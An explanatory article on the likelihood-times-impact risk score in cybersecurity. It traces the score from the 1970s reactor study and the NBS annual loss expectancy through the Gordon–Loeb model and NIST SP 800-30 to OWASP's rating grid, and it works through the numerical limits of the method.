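# Risk as likelihood times impact: the multiplicative risk score in cybersecurity and its limits

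## Likelihood, impact and the origin of their product

A cybersecurity risk assessment ranks the harmful events that an organisation might suffer, so that its managers can decide where to spend money on protection. Assessors often rank these events by multiplying how likely each one is by how much harm it would do.

Suppose a company's security team is comparing two risks. The first is phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick employees into giving up a password or paying a false invoice. This happens about 20 times a year, at an average cost of $5,000 each time. The second is a destructive attack, in which an intruder erases the company's servers and backups. This has never happened to the company, but the team estimates a 1 in 50 chance of it in any given year, at a cost of $10 million. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives $100,000 a year for phishing and $200,000 a year for the destructive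 attack, so the team ranks the destructive attack first. This procedure is ordinary, and most of what follows concerns when a team should trust it.

### Threat, vulnerability, likelihood and impact

*Risk Management & Governance* (Burnap, 2021), part of the British reference work Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, defines a vulnerability as something open to attack or misuse that could lead to an undesirable outcome, and a threat as a person, event or action that can exploit it. If a program will delete database tables when someone feeds it malicious input, the flaw is the vulnerability and the hacker who supplies the input is the threat. Neither has to be technical. Burnap counts poorly trained employees among the threats, and dependence on too few staff can be a vulnerability.

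Impact is the harm done if the event happens, measured in money or another stated unit, such as hours of lost service. Some writers call it consequence or severity.

Likelihood is more ambiguous than impact because people use the word for two different quantities. Boise State University's *Terminology & Concepts*, a textbook chapter on measuring cyber risk, distinguishes probability, which runs from 0 to 1, from frequency, which is the number of events in a period of time and has no upper limit. The two are nearly equal for rare events. If events occur independently at a steady average rate of λ a year, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−λ), so a frequency of 0.02 a year corresponds to a probability of 0.0198. At an average of one event a year the probability is only 0.63, and at 20 a year it is practically 1. If phishing losses average $5,000 each and occur 20 times a year,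 a team that multiplied by the probability instead of the frequency would estimate the loss at $5,000 a year, when the true average is $100,000.

The $200,000 attached to the destructive attack is an expected value. To find one, multiply each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Here there are two outcomes, a loss of nothing with probability 0.98 and a loss of $10 million with probability 0.02:

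0.98 × $0 + 0.02 × $10,000,000 = $200,000

When the outcomes are losses, the sum is the expected loss. "Expected" is a technical term that can mislead, since nobody expects to lose $200,000 in any particular year. The company will lose nothing in most years and $10 million in a bad one. The expected loss is the average over very many such years, or over a large number of similar companies in a single year.

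### Measured quantities and ratings

All of this arithmetic requires quantities, whose ratios are meaningful. A frequency of 20 a year is ten times a frequency of two, and $10 million is two thousand times $5,000. A quantity need not be accurate. The one-in-fifty chance of a destructive attack may be little better than a guess, but it has a definite meaning and can be wrong by a definite factor.

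Many teams work with ratings instead, which only put events in order. If the team grades likelihood from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain), it might give the destructive attack a 1 and phishing a 5. Phishing's grade is then five times as high, but its frequency is 1,000 times as high (20 a year against 0.02). The team could relabel the five grades 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, or A to E, and they would still record only that one event is more likely than another, so it makes no sense to multiply them.

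Ratings are easy to mistake for quantities because they are often written as numbers. Burnap gives "a scale of 1-10 or a percentage" as examples of a quantitative likelihood, as though the two were alike. But a 7 on a ten-point scale, unlike a percentage, is a quantity only when someone has fixed the probability it stands for.

### The reactor study

Nuclear engineers formally stated the product of likelihood and impact in the 1970s, for a practical reason. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory had estimated for the Atomic Energy Commission, then in charge of civilian nuclear power in the United States, that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. The Commission replied that the probability was exceedingly low, about one in a million per reactor per year, but conceded that no one knew the exact figure. Opponents of nuclear power seized on the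 damage estimate, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021). The public had an estimate of the impact but no credible estimate of its likelihood. In 1972 the Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate that likelihood.

Rasmussen's work appeared as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often known by its report number, WASH-1400. For comparing accidents of different kinds it adopted a technical definition:

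risk (consequences per unit of time) = frequency (events per unit of time) × magnitude (consequences per event)

The worked example is the motor car. About 15 million car accidents happened in the United States in 1971, and one in 300 was fatal:

15,000,000 accidents a year × 1 death per 300 accidents = 50,000 deaths a year

The unit "accidents" cancels out, leaving deaths per year. Dividing that figure by a population of 200 million gives the average person's risk of death, 0.00025 a year, or one chance in 4,000. The same accidents also caused 1.5 million injuries a year, about one for every ten accidents, and cost $15.8 billion. The same events therefore have at least three risks, measured in deaths, injuries and dollars, and the formula has no way to convert between them.

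The average also does not describe everyone. Another example from the study is fatal falls, which killed about one American in 10,000 each year. Nearly three quarters of the dead were 65 or older, so the average was too low for older people and too high for younger ones. A security team has the same problem when it applies an industry-wide average to its own company.

Both factors in the car example come from records. Reactors had no comparable record, because about 50 commercial plants were running and none had yet had a significant release of radioactivity. Rasmussen's team instead calculated probabilities from the failure rates of pumps and valves and from operator mistakes, and estimated roughly one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. Because the multiplication is the same in both cases, it is easy to forget that the figures were obtained so differently. The team had no figure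 for sabotage because it found no convincing way to estimate the probability.

According to Wellock, the study drew harsh criticism for unsound comparisons with other risks, incomplete data, flawed calculations and too little peer review. In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its own report. The study's standing later recovered because it had identified weaknesses that led to the Three Mile Island reactor accident. Most of the complaints concerned the study's inputs and how people used its results. The study's definition of risk raised a separate worry, which the Commission had acknowledged in the report, that people do not regard two accidents of equal calculated risk as equally bad when one is far larger.

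### The product in data processing

Computer security was moving towards the same product at the same time. Its first federal guidelines cannot have taken the idea from the published reactor study, because it had been circulating among computer specialists for at least two years when the draft of that study came out in August 1974. Boise State University's account goes back to a 1972 workshop co-sponsored by the National Bureau of Standards (the federal measurement agency, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology). A working group there drew on the ideas of one of its members, the IBM engineer Robert Courtney, and proposed estimating the probability and financial impact of six events: the accidental or deliberate destruction, disclosure or modification of data.

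In June 1974 the Bureau put the method into official guidance. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974) told federal computer managers to multiply each potential loss by the probability of the threat behind it, and called the result the annual loss expectancy (ALE). The guidelines' example is a computer centre that suffers power failures of four different lengths:

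| Length of delay | Loss | Annual probability | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | $3,000 | 0.75 | $2,250 |
| Four hours | $21,000 | 0.31 | $6,510 |
| Eight hours | $67,000 | 0.10 | $6,700 |
| One day | $260,000 | 0.09 | $23,400 |
| Total | | | $38,860 |

This calculation is also an expected value, but it adds four products instead of using the single product for the destructive attack. The day-long failure is the least likely of the four but accounts for 60% of the total.

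Utilities and building engineers could supply figures for power failures, but for human acts, the Bureau warned, "there is no easy way to estimate probability of occurrence". It still worked through an example in which a programmer tampers with payment software. The example assumes that the programmer would steal no more than once in every ten program changes and would take less than 1% of each payment run, because a theft of 1% would certainly be discovered. The expected loss across three payment tasks came to $155,000 a year. The Bureau then said that this might seem improbable and showed how revising the assumptions could reduce it to $20,000. The arithmetic was correct in both cases, and nearly all of the eightfold difference came from judgment about what a dishonest employee would do. The Bureau defended the exercise on the grounds that it still showed which tasks deserved attention.

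Federal agencies were slow to take the advice. In *Automated Systems Security* (1979), the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that ten civil agencies usually chose safeguards by intuition and largely ignored technical guidance from the National Bureau of Standards. The White House budget office had already made risk analysis compulsory in a circular of July 1978. The Bureau's *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979) was published in August 1979 to help agencies comply. It credits its procedure to Courtney and states that loss equals impact times frequency of occurrence, with both estimates rounded to steps of ten to save time.

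### Why the product appealed

The attraction was mainly economic. *Security risk assessment in electronic data processing systems* (Courtney, 1977) argued that an organisation should choose its safeguards by comparing their benefits with their costs. A safeguard's benefit is the risk it removes, so measuring the benefit requires a number for the risk. The National Bureau of Standards had already made it a rule in 1974 that a safeguard should cost less per year than it saves in expected annual loss. Under this rule, a generator that prevented every power failure in the table would be worth buying if it cost less than $38,860 a year.

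The loss and the safeguard can be compared only if they share a unit. The Bureau chose dollars per year, using the year for convenience because agencies budget annually. In *Automatic Data Processing Risk Assessment*, an interim guide that adapted Courtney's method for federal use, Reed (1977) expected some readers to find it callous to price human suffering. She replied that courts do so whenever they award damages, and that nobody had found a better common denominator.

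The method also had the advantage of working with rough figures. The National Bureau of Standards held in 1979 that estimates within a factor of ten were accurate enough for most purposes. That is reasonable when one expected loss is $300 and another is $3 million. It is much less adequate in a case like the phishing and the destructive attack, where the expected losses differ by a factor of two. If the real chance of the destructive attack is one in 500 rather than one in 50, its expected loss falls to $20,000 and the ranking reverses.

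In the 1970s and 1980s, regulators prized risk analysis because they associated it with objectivity, control and efficiency, but practitioners disputed its value, according to *Measuring Risk*, a history of these debates (Slayton, 2015).

### Three meanings of "likelihood times impact"

The phrase has since acquired three meanings, and people can argue about it at length before they notice that they are using different ones.

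A definition of risk can include likelihood and impact without requiring that they be multiplied. In the summary of its reactor study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote only that risk involves both the likelihood and the consequences of an event. Burnap takes a similar view from the risk scholar Ortwin Renn, whose definition requires outcomes that affect what people value, some possibility that they occur, and a formula to combine the two, but does not specify which formula.

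Multiplying likelihood by impact can also be a calculation of expected loss, as in the car example and the table of power failures. The inputs are then a frequency or probability and an average harm per event, and the result is in deaths or dollars per year. With enough years of records, somebody could check whether that result was wrong.

The product can also be a score made from ratings. A team rates an event 3 out of 5 for likelihood and 4 out of 5 for impact, multiplies the two, and records a risk score of 12. The analysts of 1979 also picked grades from a short list, numbered 1 to 8, but each grade stood for a specific sum of money or frequency, so their results were still in dollars per year. A score of 12 has no unit, so a team cannot compare it with the annual price of a safeguard, the comparison Courtney and the Bureau wanted the product for.

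## The product as expected yearly loss

The National Bureau of Standards wanted to compare a safeguard's price with the loss it prevents, which requires knowing the average yearly loss. Multiplying the number of events expected per year by the average loss per event gives that figure, as long as a few conditions hold.

### Why multiplication is correct

Let N be the number of events in a year and X the loss from one event. If the company suffers exactly n events, and each has the same expected loss E[X], then the expected total for the year is n × E[X]. The number of events varies from year to year, so the remaining step is to average over its possible values. That replaces n with its own average, E[N]:

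E[total loss] = E[N] × E[X]

The expected yearly loss is 20 × $5,000 for phishing and 0.02 × $10 million for the destructive attack. The losses do not have to be equal or independent of one another.

The events must share an average loss, and that average must be the mean. Suppose 19 of the 20 phishing losses in a year cost $1,000 each and the last, a false invoice, costs $81,000. The mean is $5,000. A manager asked what an incident typically costs will probably say $1,000, which makes the product $20,000, a fifth of the actual $100,000. When events differ this much, it is safer to treat them as separate risks, each with its own frequency and average.

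The derivation also assumes that the average loss per incident does not depend on the number of incidents. Suppose half of all years are quiet, with 10 incidents at $2,000 each, and half are bad, with 30 incidents at $8,000 each because an overworked staff responds slowly. The average number of incidents is 20 and the average of the two yearly figures for loss per incident is $5,000, so the product is again $100,000. But a quiet year costs $20,000 and a bad one $240,000, so the true average is $130,000. The team can correct this by averaging the loss over incidents instead of years. One quiet year and one bad year together have 40 incidents costing $260,000, or $6,500 each, and 20 × $6,500 is $130,000.

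Both averages must also be finite, which is not true of every distribution of losses.

### Why expected losses add

A company's total expected loss is the sum of the expected losses from each of its risks, even when the risks are related. If two data centres each have a 1 in 100 chance a year of a flood that costs $10 million, the expected yearly loss is $100,000 for each and $200,000 for the pair, whether or not the floods are related. If the centres are far apart and flood independently, the chance of losing both in the same year is 1 in 10,000. If they stand on the same river and always flood together, it is 1 in 100. This difference can be ignored when drawing up an annual budget, but it matters when judging whether the company would survive a bad year.

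Expected losses are convenient for budgeting because each department can estimate its own and the finance office can add them up without working out how the risks are connected. An analyst can also add across threats to find the expected loss for one data file, or across files to find the expected loss from one threat, as Morse (1980) described in *A Comparison of Risk Assessment Methodologies*, a review of five methods for the US Navy.

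Addition requires the analyst to count each loss only once. If an intruder gets in through a phishing email and then erases the servers, the damage belongs under phishing or under the destructive attack, but not both. Neugent, Gilligan and colleagues (1985) reviewed security evaluation methods for the Bureau in *Technology Assessment*. They reported that risk assessments avoided double counting by sorting harm into classes that did not overlap, such as disclosure and destruction, but they judged that no existing method dealt adequately with risks that affect one another. Adding is still correct for such risks, but each frequency has to include the events that other events set off, and a team that estimates every threat in isolation will tend to leave those out.

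An annual budget based on expected loss can also look wrong for a long time. The company's expected loss from destructive attacks is $2 million over ten years, but there is an 82% chance that no such attack happens in that time.

### The 1979 procedure

The Bureau's guideline of August 1979, usually known by its number, FIPS 65, turned the product into a routine that a team could carry out with a worksheet. The team begins with three lists: what it would cost to replace the equipment, buildings and data, which threats the facility actually faces, and which safeguards it already has. It then goes through the organisation's applications, or the data files that each one uses. For each it asks how an event might modify the data, destroy them, disclose them or interrupt processing. In every case it estimates an impact and a frequency and rounds both to a step in this table:

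| Index | Impact (i) | Frequency (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | Once in 300 years |
| 2 | $100 | Once in 30 years |
| 3 | $1,000 | Once in 3 years |
| 4 | $10,000 | Once in 100 days |
| 5 | $100,000 | Once in 10 days |
| 6 | $1 million | Once a day |
| 7 | $10 million | 10 times a day |
| 8 | $100 million | 100 times a day |

An impact index of i stands for I = 10^i dollars, and a frequency index of f stands for F = 10^(f−3)/3 events a year. (The formula treats 1,000 days as three years, so it is about 9% too low for the frequencies given in days.) Multiplying the two gives the annual loss expectancy:

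ALE = I × F = 10^(f+i−3)/3

An event that costs $1 million once every 30 years (i = 6, f = 2) has the same ALE as one that costs $1,000 once every ten days (i = 3, f = 5), because the indices sum to 8 in both cases. That ALE is 10^5/3, or about $33,000 a year, which the guideline's look-up table rounds to $30,000.

The indices are logarithms, so adding them multiplies the quantities they stand for. A team that multiplied the indices instead would get 12 for the rare event and 15 for the frequent one, although both have the same expected loss.

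The team writes i, f and the ALE on the worksheet and keeps a running total for each threat. At this stage it ignores existing safeguards, so it estimates the losses of a computer centre without its locks, guards and sprinklers. Morse found this "somewhat strange" and expected it to complicate the work needlessly.

### Rough estimates and events with no history

The Bureau defended its factor-of-ten tolerance by arguing that it makes no significant difference to the overall result whether a team estimates the damage at $110,000 or $145,000, or expects an event 12 times a year or 30. It added that the team could refine particular figures later if the choice of a safeguard depended on them.

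However, multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. A team that rounds to the nearest step on the table can be wrong by a factor of about 3.2 in both the impact and the frequency, so rounding alone can make the ALE wrong by a factor of ten. If the original estimates are each wrong by a factor of ten, the product can be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The company in the earlier example would round its phishing losses to $10,000 once in ten days and the destructive attack to $10 million once in 30 years. Both ALEs would then be $333,000, while the unrounded figures are $100,000 and $200,000, so rounding overstates both risks and hides the difference between them.

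Morse thought powers of ten were sensible for a first pass because most of the estimates were so imprecise, but pointed out that using them loses accuracy where it exists. For example, a manager may know the replacement price of a disk drive to the dollar.

For events that had never happened, the Bureau recommended common sense and gave the example of a payment system with good automatic checks on the number of cheques and their total value. Between a hundred and a thousand people know that they could change a recipient's address without much risk of detection and have the cheque delivered to an accomplice. The Bureau reasoned that somebody would surely do this more often than once in 30 years, and probably much less often than once in ten days, which left once in three years or once in a hundred days. If only one or two hundred people know of the weakness, the team should choose once in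 three years. If nearly a thousand know, or if management tolerates some dishonesty, it should choose once in a hundred days.

The method is useful because it rules out most of the table and makes the team state its reasons. Its two answers also imply a fairly consistent rate of theft, roughly one per year for every 300 to 450 people who know of the weakness. But the example's only support for that rate is the sense that other rates would be surprising, and the last choice alone changes the ALE tenfold.

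### Setting a safeguard's cost against the loss it removes

Once the team has its ALEs, it lists the threats from the largest to the smallest and sets possible safeguards against them. For each combination it estimates how much ALE the safeguard would remove, what it would cost per year, and the difference. In the Bureau's example, measure A works against three threats and measure B against four:

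| | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE removed | $34,000 | $42,000 | $58,000 |
| Annual cost | $10,000 | $17,000 | $27,000 |
| Net saving | $24,000 | $25,000 | $31,000 |

(The guideline describes the $31,000 as a reduction in ALE, but it fits the other figures only as a saving after costs. The $58,000 follows from that reading.)

Expected losses can be added across risks, but the benefits of safeguards can't be added when they protect against some of the same losses. A and B together remove $58,000, rather than the $76,000 they would remove if they were independent. With B already in place, A costs $10,000 and removes a further $16,000, so on expected loss alone the agency should buy both. The Bureau, however, thought that some agencies would want the extra protection while others, with less sensitive work, would prefer to keep the $10,000.

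The exercise could also reveal savings that cost almost nothing. In another of the Bureau's examples, a hypothetical agency kept its planning and budget files online throughout the workday, although hardly anyone used them. The agency could avoid an exposure of several million dollars by keeping the files on a separate machine and making them available only on a schedule or on request. The only cost would be that of reviewing what the system needed to do.

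### How much to spend: the Gordon–Loeb model

The guideline compares safeguards already identified. A more general question is how much to spend on protection at all. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), by the economists Gordon and Loeb, gives the best-known answer based on expected loss.

Their model covers one set of information, one threat and one period. L is the probability that an attack is attempted times the money lost if it succeeds, and v, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attempt succeeds. The expected loss without further spending is therefore vL. If the destructive attack would cost $10 million, is attempted in one year out of ten and succeeds in one attempt out of five, then L is $1 million, v is 0.2 and vL is again $200,000.

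Spending z dollars lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v). The company should choose the z that makes the expected net benefit as large as possible:

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

At the best level of spending, z*, the last dollar reduces expected loss by exactly one dollar. Each additional dollar reduces it by less than a dollar.

The best amount to spend depends on the shape of S. Gordon and Loeb assumed that a system with no vulnerability stays invulnerable, that spending nothing leaves vulnerability unchanged, and that each further dollar reduces the probability of a breach by less than the one before. One formula that meets these conditions is S = v/(1 + z/50,000). With this formula, the first $50,000 halves the expected loss from $200,000 to $100,000, while the next $50,000 reduces it by only about $33,000. The best choice is to spend $50,000, a quarter of the original expected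 loss, and accept the remaining expected loss of $100,000.

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for the two families of formulas they examined, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. The limit here is therefore about $74,000, not 37% of the $10 million at stake.

They left open whether the limit holds more generally. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits Baryshnikov and Lelarge with separately proving that it does if S is log-convex. In plain terms, each further dollar must remove no larger a fraction of the remaining breach probability than the dollar before it. The reason takes only a few lines. Let g be the fraction that the last dollar removes at the optimum. That dollar saves exactly one dollar, so the expected loss still remaining must be 1/g. Every earlier dollar removed a fraction of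 at least g, so the remaining loss is at most vL × e^(−gz*). Putting these together gives

z*/(vL) ≤ gz* × e^(−gz*)

and an expression of the form x × e^(−x) is never greater than 1/e.

Some threats do not behave like this. Hausken (2006), in *Returns to information security investment*, gave the first counterexamples, though he changed several of the model's conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, kept the original conditions and found cases where the best spending comes arbitrarily close to 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped one technical requirement, that the second derivative of S be continuous, he could raise that share towards 100%. His examples start from threats that a company can remove completely for a fixed sum. If $190,000 would eliminate an expected loss of $200,000, and each dollar up to that point reduces the loss by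 nearly the same amount, the company should spend almost all of the $190,000.

Willemson also objected that nobody had shown that either of the original families of curves describes a real security measure. That seems the more serious problem for a manager, who cannot know which curve applies. The 37% limit has been proved only for certain curves, so a company that treats it as a general ceiling on security spending may refuse a safeguard worth buying.

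*Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) shows that, for one of the Gordon–Loeb families, the best spending can be zero both when vulnerability is low and when it is very high. When vulnerability is very high, the expected loss is large, but spending reduces it too little to be worthwhile. Ranking risks by ALE therefore doesn't show where to spend first.

The model also holds the threat constant. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* models an attacker who also chooses how much to invest, and finds that the defender's best spending is generally well above the Gordon–Loeb figure.

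### The dispute over ALE

Long before Gordon and Loeb, practitioners argued about whether anyone could supply the numbers. Neugent and colleagues quote a 1977 assessment by Glaseman, Turn and Gaines, who found practically no data on the losses that existing computer systems had suffered. They argued that without data, evaluations of security "must remain completely subjective". They left open whether anyone could ever develop a quantitative method. Campbell and Sands wrote in 1979 that attempts to put every factor into numbers usually gave misleading results, except in highly specific situations.

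The labour was another complaint. Reed had reported an industry estimate that a team could consider at most about 2,000 data files a month, even in the best conditions. FIPS 65 asked for a separate frequency and impact for every threat to every file, in each of four kinds of harm. For 100 files with ten threats each, that makes 8,000 estimates. Morse considered the formula sound but the number of estimates excessive, and found that the guideline gave little help in making them, so that good results depended on a skilled team working for a considerable time. A checklist of 954 questions, which one knowledgeable person could apply in about a week, might be better value. Morse suggested that it would be interesting to see a risk assessment justify its own cost by its own techniques. (On labour, Morse's comparison favoured a method that Morse's own employer, the System Development Corporation,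 had designed for the Navy.)

Critics also worried that a figure in dollars looked more certain than it was. Morse reviewed an Air Force method that let a facility skip the search for new safeguards if its ALE was below 10% of the value of its assets, with no reason given for the 10% threshold. Neugent and colleagues warned that numbers could hide faulty assumptions, and that two teams using the same method on the same system often reached different findings. They found little evidence on whether the methods worked, partly because organisations kept their results secret.

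Defenders had reasonable answers to some of these criticisms. Insurers had statistics on fires and floods, and equipment has a price, so even sceptics generally accepted the figures for those risks. A result in dollars could also justify a request for money, which a checklist could not. On events without a record, Neugent and colleagues cite Courtney, the IBM engineer behind the method, who had argued that people naturally dwell on things that might happen but never have, and should save their concern for events probable enough to justify action. This is good advice about priorities, but it does not make up for the missing data, because deciding that an event is too improbable to matter requires an estimate of its probability.

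The historical study *Measuring Risk* concludes that the analyses were valuable more for what an organisation could learn by making them than for their accuracy as measurements. It adds that many organisations were tempted to do them mechanically, without learning much. The cheque example fits this view, because a team that works through it finds out how many people can redirect a payment, which is useful to know whatever frequency the team estimates.

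The Bureau wrote in FIPS 65 that risk analysis was still evolving and that forcing every agency to use the same method would hold it back. The Bureau's successor, NIST, withdrew the guideline on 25 August 1995. By then the White House's Office of Management and Budget was proposing to stop requiring formal risk analyses. Its *Management of Federal Information Resources* (1996) records that some commenters feared they could not convince senior managers that security was necessary without the analyses, while others said the analyses were not worth their cost. The office dropped the requirement because a formal analysis was too complex and detailed to suit every system. It still expected agencies to assess their risks, but emphasized managing risk instead of measuring it. NIST's list of withdrawn standards names Special Publication 800-30 as the replacement for FIPS 65, although that guide did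 not appear until 2002.

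## How security standards and laws turn the product into a score

When NIST replaced FIPS 65, it kept the multiplication but stopped using dollar amounts. *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (Stoneburner, Goguen and Feringa, 2002) advised federal agencies to multiply a rating for likelihood by a rating for impact. This guide, SP 800-30, is the clearest official source for the risk score, but NIST has since withdrawn it. Most standards and laws now in use make risk depend on likelihood and impact but let organisations decide how to combine them.

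### The 2002 guide

An assessor using the 2002 guide rates likelihood and impact for one threat and one vulnerability at a time. Likelihood is High if the attacker is highly motivated and capable and the safeguards are ineffective. It is Medium if the attacker is motivated and capable but the safeguards may work, and Low if the attacker lacks motivation or ability, or if the safeguards are good. Impact is High if the event could cause a very costly loss of major assets, seriously harm the organisation's mission, or kill or seriously injure someone. It is Medium for costly losses or lesser injuries, and Low for the loss of some assets or a noticeable effect on the mission.

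Each level has a number, and the assessor multiplies the two:

| Likelihood | Low impact (10) | Medium impact (50) | High impact (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (1.0) | 10, Low | 50, Medium | 100, High |
| Medium (0.5) | 5, Low | 25, Medium | 50, Medium |
| Low (0.1) | 1, Low | 5, Low | 10, Low |

A score from 1 to 10 is Low, a score above 10 and up to 50 is Medium, and anything above 50 is High. Only one of the nine cells is High, and an unlikely event is rated Low no matter how much harm it would do.

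The label determines how the agency must respond. For a High risk, the agency needs a corrective action plan as soon as possible, though the system may keep running in the meantime. A Medium risk needs a plan within a reasonable period. For a Low risk, the official who authorises the system decides whether to act at all. Stoneburner and colleagues allowed agencies to use grids of four or five levels instead, in which a Very High risk might require shutting the system down. They also suggested setting aside any risk that scored below 1. The agency would record it in case its likelihood or impact changed, but would not send it to management.

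The inputs are ratings, although they resemble those used to calculate an expected loss. The guide describes 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1 as probabilities, but an assessor chooses among them by judging the attacker's motivation and the quality of the safeguards, without specifying a time period. Medium is scored as 0.5, but an assessor who picks it has not estimated a 50% chance of an event. The impact values have no unit, so the same 100 can represent a ruined data centre or a death. The guide acknowledges that the resulting levels may be subjective.

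Two of the nine cells score exactly 50, the highest score that still counts as Medium. If the guide had assigned medium impact a value of 51 instead of 50, which its definitions of the levels would equally allow, an event with high likelihood and medium impact would be rated High.

The company from the earlier example might rate its phishing losses as High likelihood and Low impact, which gives 1.0 × 10 = 10, and the destructive attack as Low likelihood and High impact, which gives 0.1 × 100 = 10. Both scores count as Low risk, so the authorising official could accept either risk without further work.

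Stoneburner and colleagues still wanted agencies to show that the reduction in risk justified a safeguard's cost, but they acknowledged that qualitative impact ratings make this difficult.

### Revision 1: tables in place of multiplication

NIST withdrew the guide in September 2012 and replaced it with SP 800-30 Revision 1, *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, written with the defence and intelligence agencies. The new guide describes risk as "typically a function of" an event's impact and likelihood. NIST adds in a footnote that the guide's risk model "does not specify algorithms for combining values". Organisations may choose their own method, and NIST offers its scales and tables as a starting point.

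The sample scales have five levels. Each level has a range out of 100 and a single value out of 10, and for accidents and natural events NIST also supplies frequencies:

| Level | Range out of 100 | Value out of 10 | Frequency of accidents and natural events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | 96–100 | 10 | More than 100 times a year |
| High | 80–95 | 8 | 10 to 100 times a year |
| Moderate | 21–79 | 5 | 1 to 10 times a year |
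| Low | 5–20 | 2 | Less than once a year, but more than once in 10 years |
| Very Low | 0–4 | 0 | Less than once in 10 years |

For attacks, NIST's likelihood scale gives no frequencies, only phrases that range from "almost certain" to "highly unlikely". The assessor is supposed to choose a phrase by considering the attacker's intent, capability and choice of targets within a stated period, such as the next year. If an event is almost certain in that period, the assessor may also consider its frequency, which partly solves the problem of an event that happens 20 times a year. NIST also warns that its "likelihood" is a score the assessor assigns from evidence and judgment, not a likelihood in the statistical sense.

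The values out of 10 are unsuitable for multiplication because Very Low is worth 0. A team that multiplied likelihood by impact would score every event of very low likelihood as 0, even one that would destroy the company. NIST does not tell teams to multiply these values, but it is easy to do in a spreadsheet.

NIST calls such scales semi-quantitative because their numbers do not keep their meaning outside the assessment. Its example divides a 100-point scale into five bins, including 36 to 70 and 71 to 85. NIST calls the difference between 70 and 71 relatively insignificant and the difference between 36 and 70 relatively significant. A manager who sees only the bin labels would draw the wrong conclusion in both cases, because 70 and 71 fall in different bins and 36 and 70 fall in the same one.

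Revision 1 also splits likelihood in two. The assessor rates how likely it is that someone will start the attack (or that the accident will happen), and then how likely the event is to cause harm once it has begun. One table combines these two ratings into an overall likelihood. A second table combines the overall likelihood with the impact to give the level of risk:

| Impact | Very Low likelihood | Low likelihood | Moderate likelihood | High or Very High likelihood |
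|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | Low | Moderate | High | Very High |
| High | Low | Low | Moderate | High |
| Moderate | Very Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Low | Very Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low |

An event of very low likelihood and very high impact is therefore a Low risk. NIST says a Low risk could be expected to have a limited adverse effect, but it defines Very High impact as multiple severe or catastrophic effects. These descriptions are compatible only if "expected" is meant in its statistical sense, and many readers will not read it that way.

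In the table, unlike in a product, likelihood can lower the risk below the level of impact but can't raise it above that level. High and Very High likelihood share a column because NIST's results for them are identical. If two kinds of hardware fault each cost $5,000 per occurrence, but one happens 12 times a year and the other 300 times, their expected annual losses are $60,000 and $1.5 million. Both are Low risks in the table if $5,000 is a minor loss for the company.

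Splitting the likelihood can change the answer. Suppose, as before, that somebody attempts the destructive attack in one year out of ten and succeeds in one attempt out of five. If the team reads the ranges out of 100 as percentages, each rating is Low. NIST's first table combines Low and Low into an overall likelihood of Low, and with Very High impact the risk is Moderate. But one tenth times one fifth is 2%, which belongs in the Very Low range. A team that rated the 2% directly would find the same attack to be a Low risk. (The first table has a related oddity. As FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* objects, on behalf of a rival method, its overall likelihood can be higher than the likelihood that anyone attacks in the first place.)

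The ratings in the cells are also matters of judgment, and NIST changed some of them before publication. Its 2011 draft rated an event of Very High likelihood and Low impact as a Moderate risk, but the final version rates it Low. NIST lowered six of the 25 cells by one level, all for events of High or Very High likelihood. The rating for the company's phishing losses would have fallen from Moderate to Low with no change in the number or cost of incidents.

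An appendix to the same draft advised organisations with too many risks at about the same level to ask first how much harm each would do now and in the future. If that did not separate the risks, they were to compare the expected loss from a single occurrence and, for events that could recur, the total expected loss over the period.

Revision 1 of SP 800-30 is still current. NIST's page for the guide lists no version after September 2012. NIST's *News & Updates* for late August to early December 2026 announces new drafts of several related guides, including those on industrial systems and enterprise risk, but no revision of this one.

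### OWASP: a product in name

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, has a method for rating flaws in applications. The method begins with what OWASP calls the standard risk model, "Risk = Likelihood * Impact", but the procedure that follows contains no multiplication.

A tester who finds a flaw scores eight factors for likelihood, each from 0 to 9. Four cover the attackers' skill, their motive, the access or resources they need, and the size of their group. The other four are how easy the flaw is to discover, how easy it is to exploit, how widely attackers know of it, and how likely the company is to detect its use. The average of the eight scores is the overall likelihood, which is low below 3, medium from 3 to below 6, and high from 6 upwards.

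OWASP averages technical and business impact separately. Technical impact covers the loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability (whether anyone can trace the attacker's actions). Business impact covers financial damage, harm to reputation, breaches of legal or other obligations, and privacy violations. OWASP prefers the business figure if the tester has good enough information to estimate it.

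In OWASP's worked example, the eight likelihood scores are 5, 2, 7, 1, 3, 6, 9 and 2. They average 4.375, which is medium. (Some of them, such as the 1 for group size, are not among the options that OWASP offers for that factor.) The technical impact averages 7.25, which is high, and the business impact averages 2.25, which is low. The tester then reads the severity from a grid:

| Impact | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
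|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Note | Low | Medium |

The flaw's severity is High when rated by technical impact and Low when rated by business impact. OWASP uses the Low rating, and gives the example to show why testers need to understand the business.

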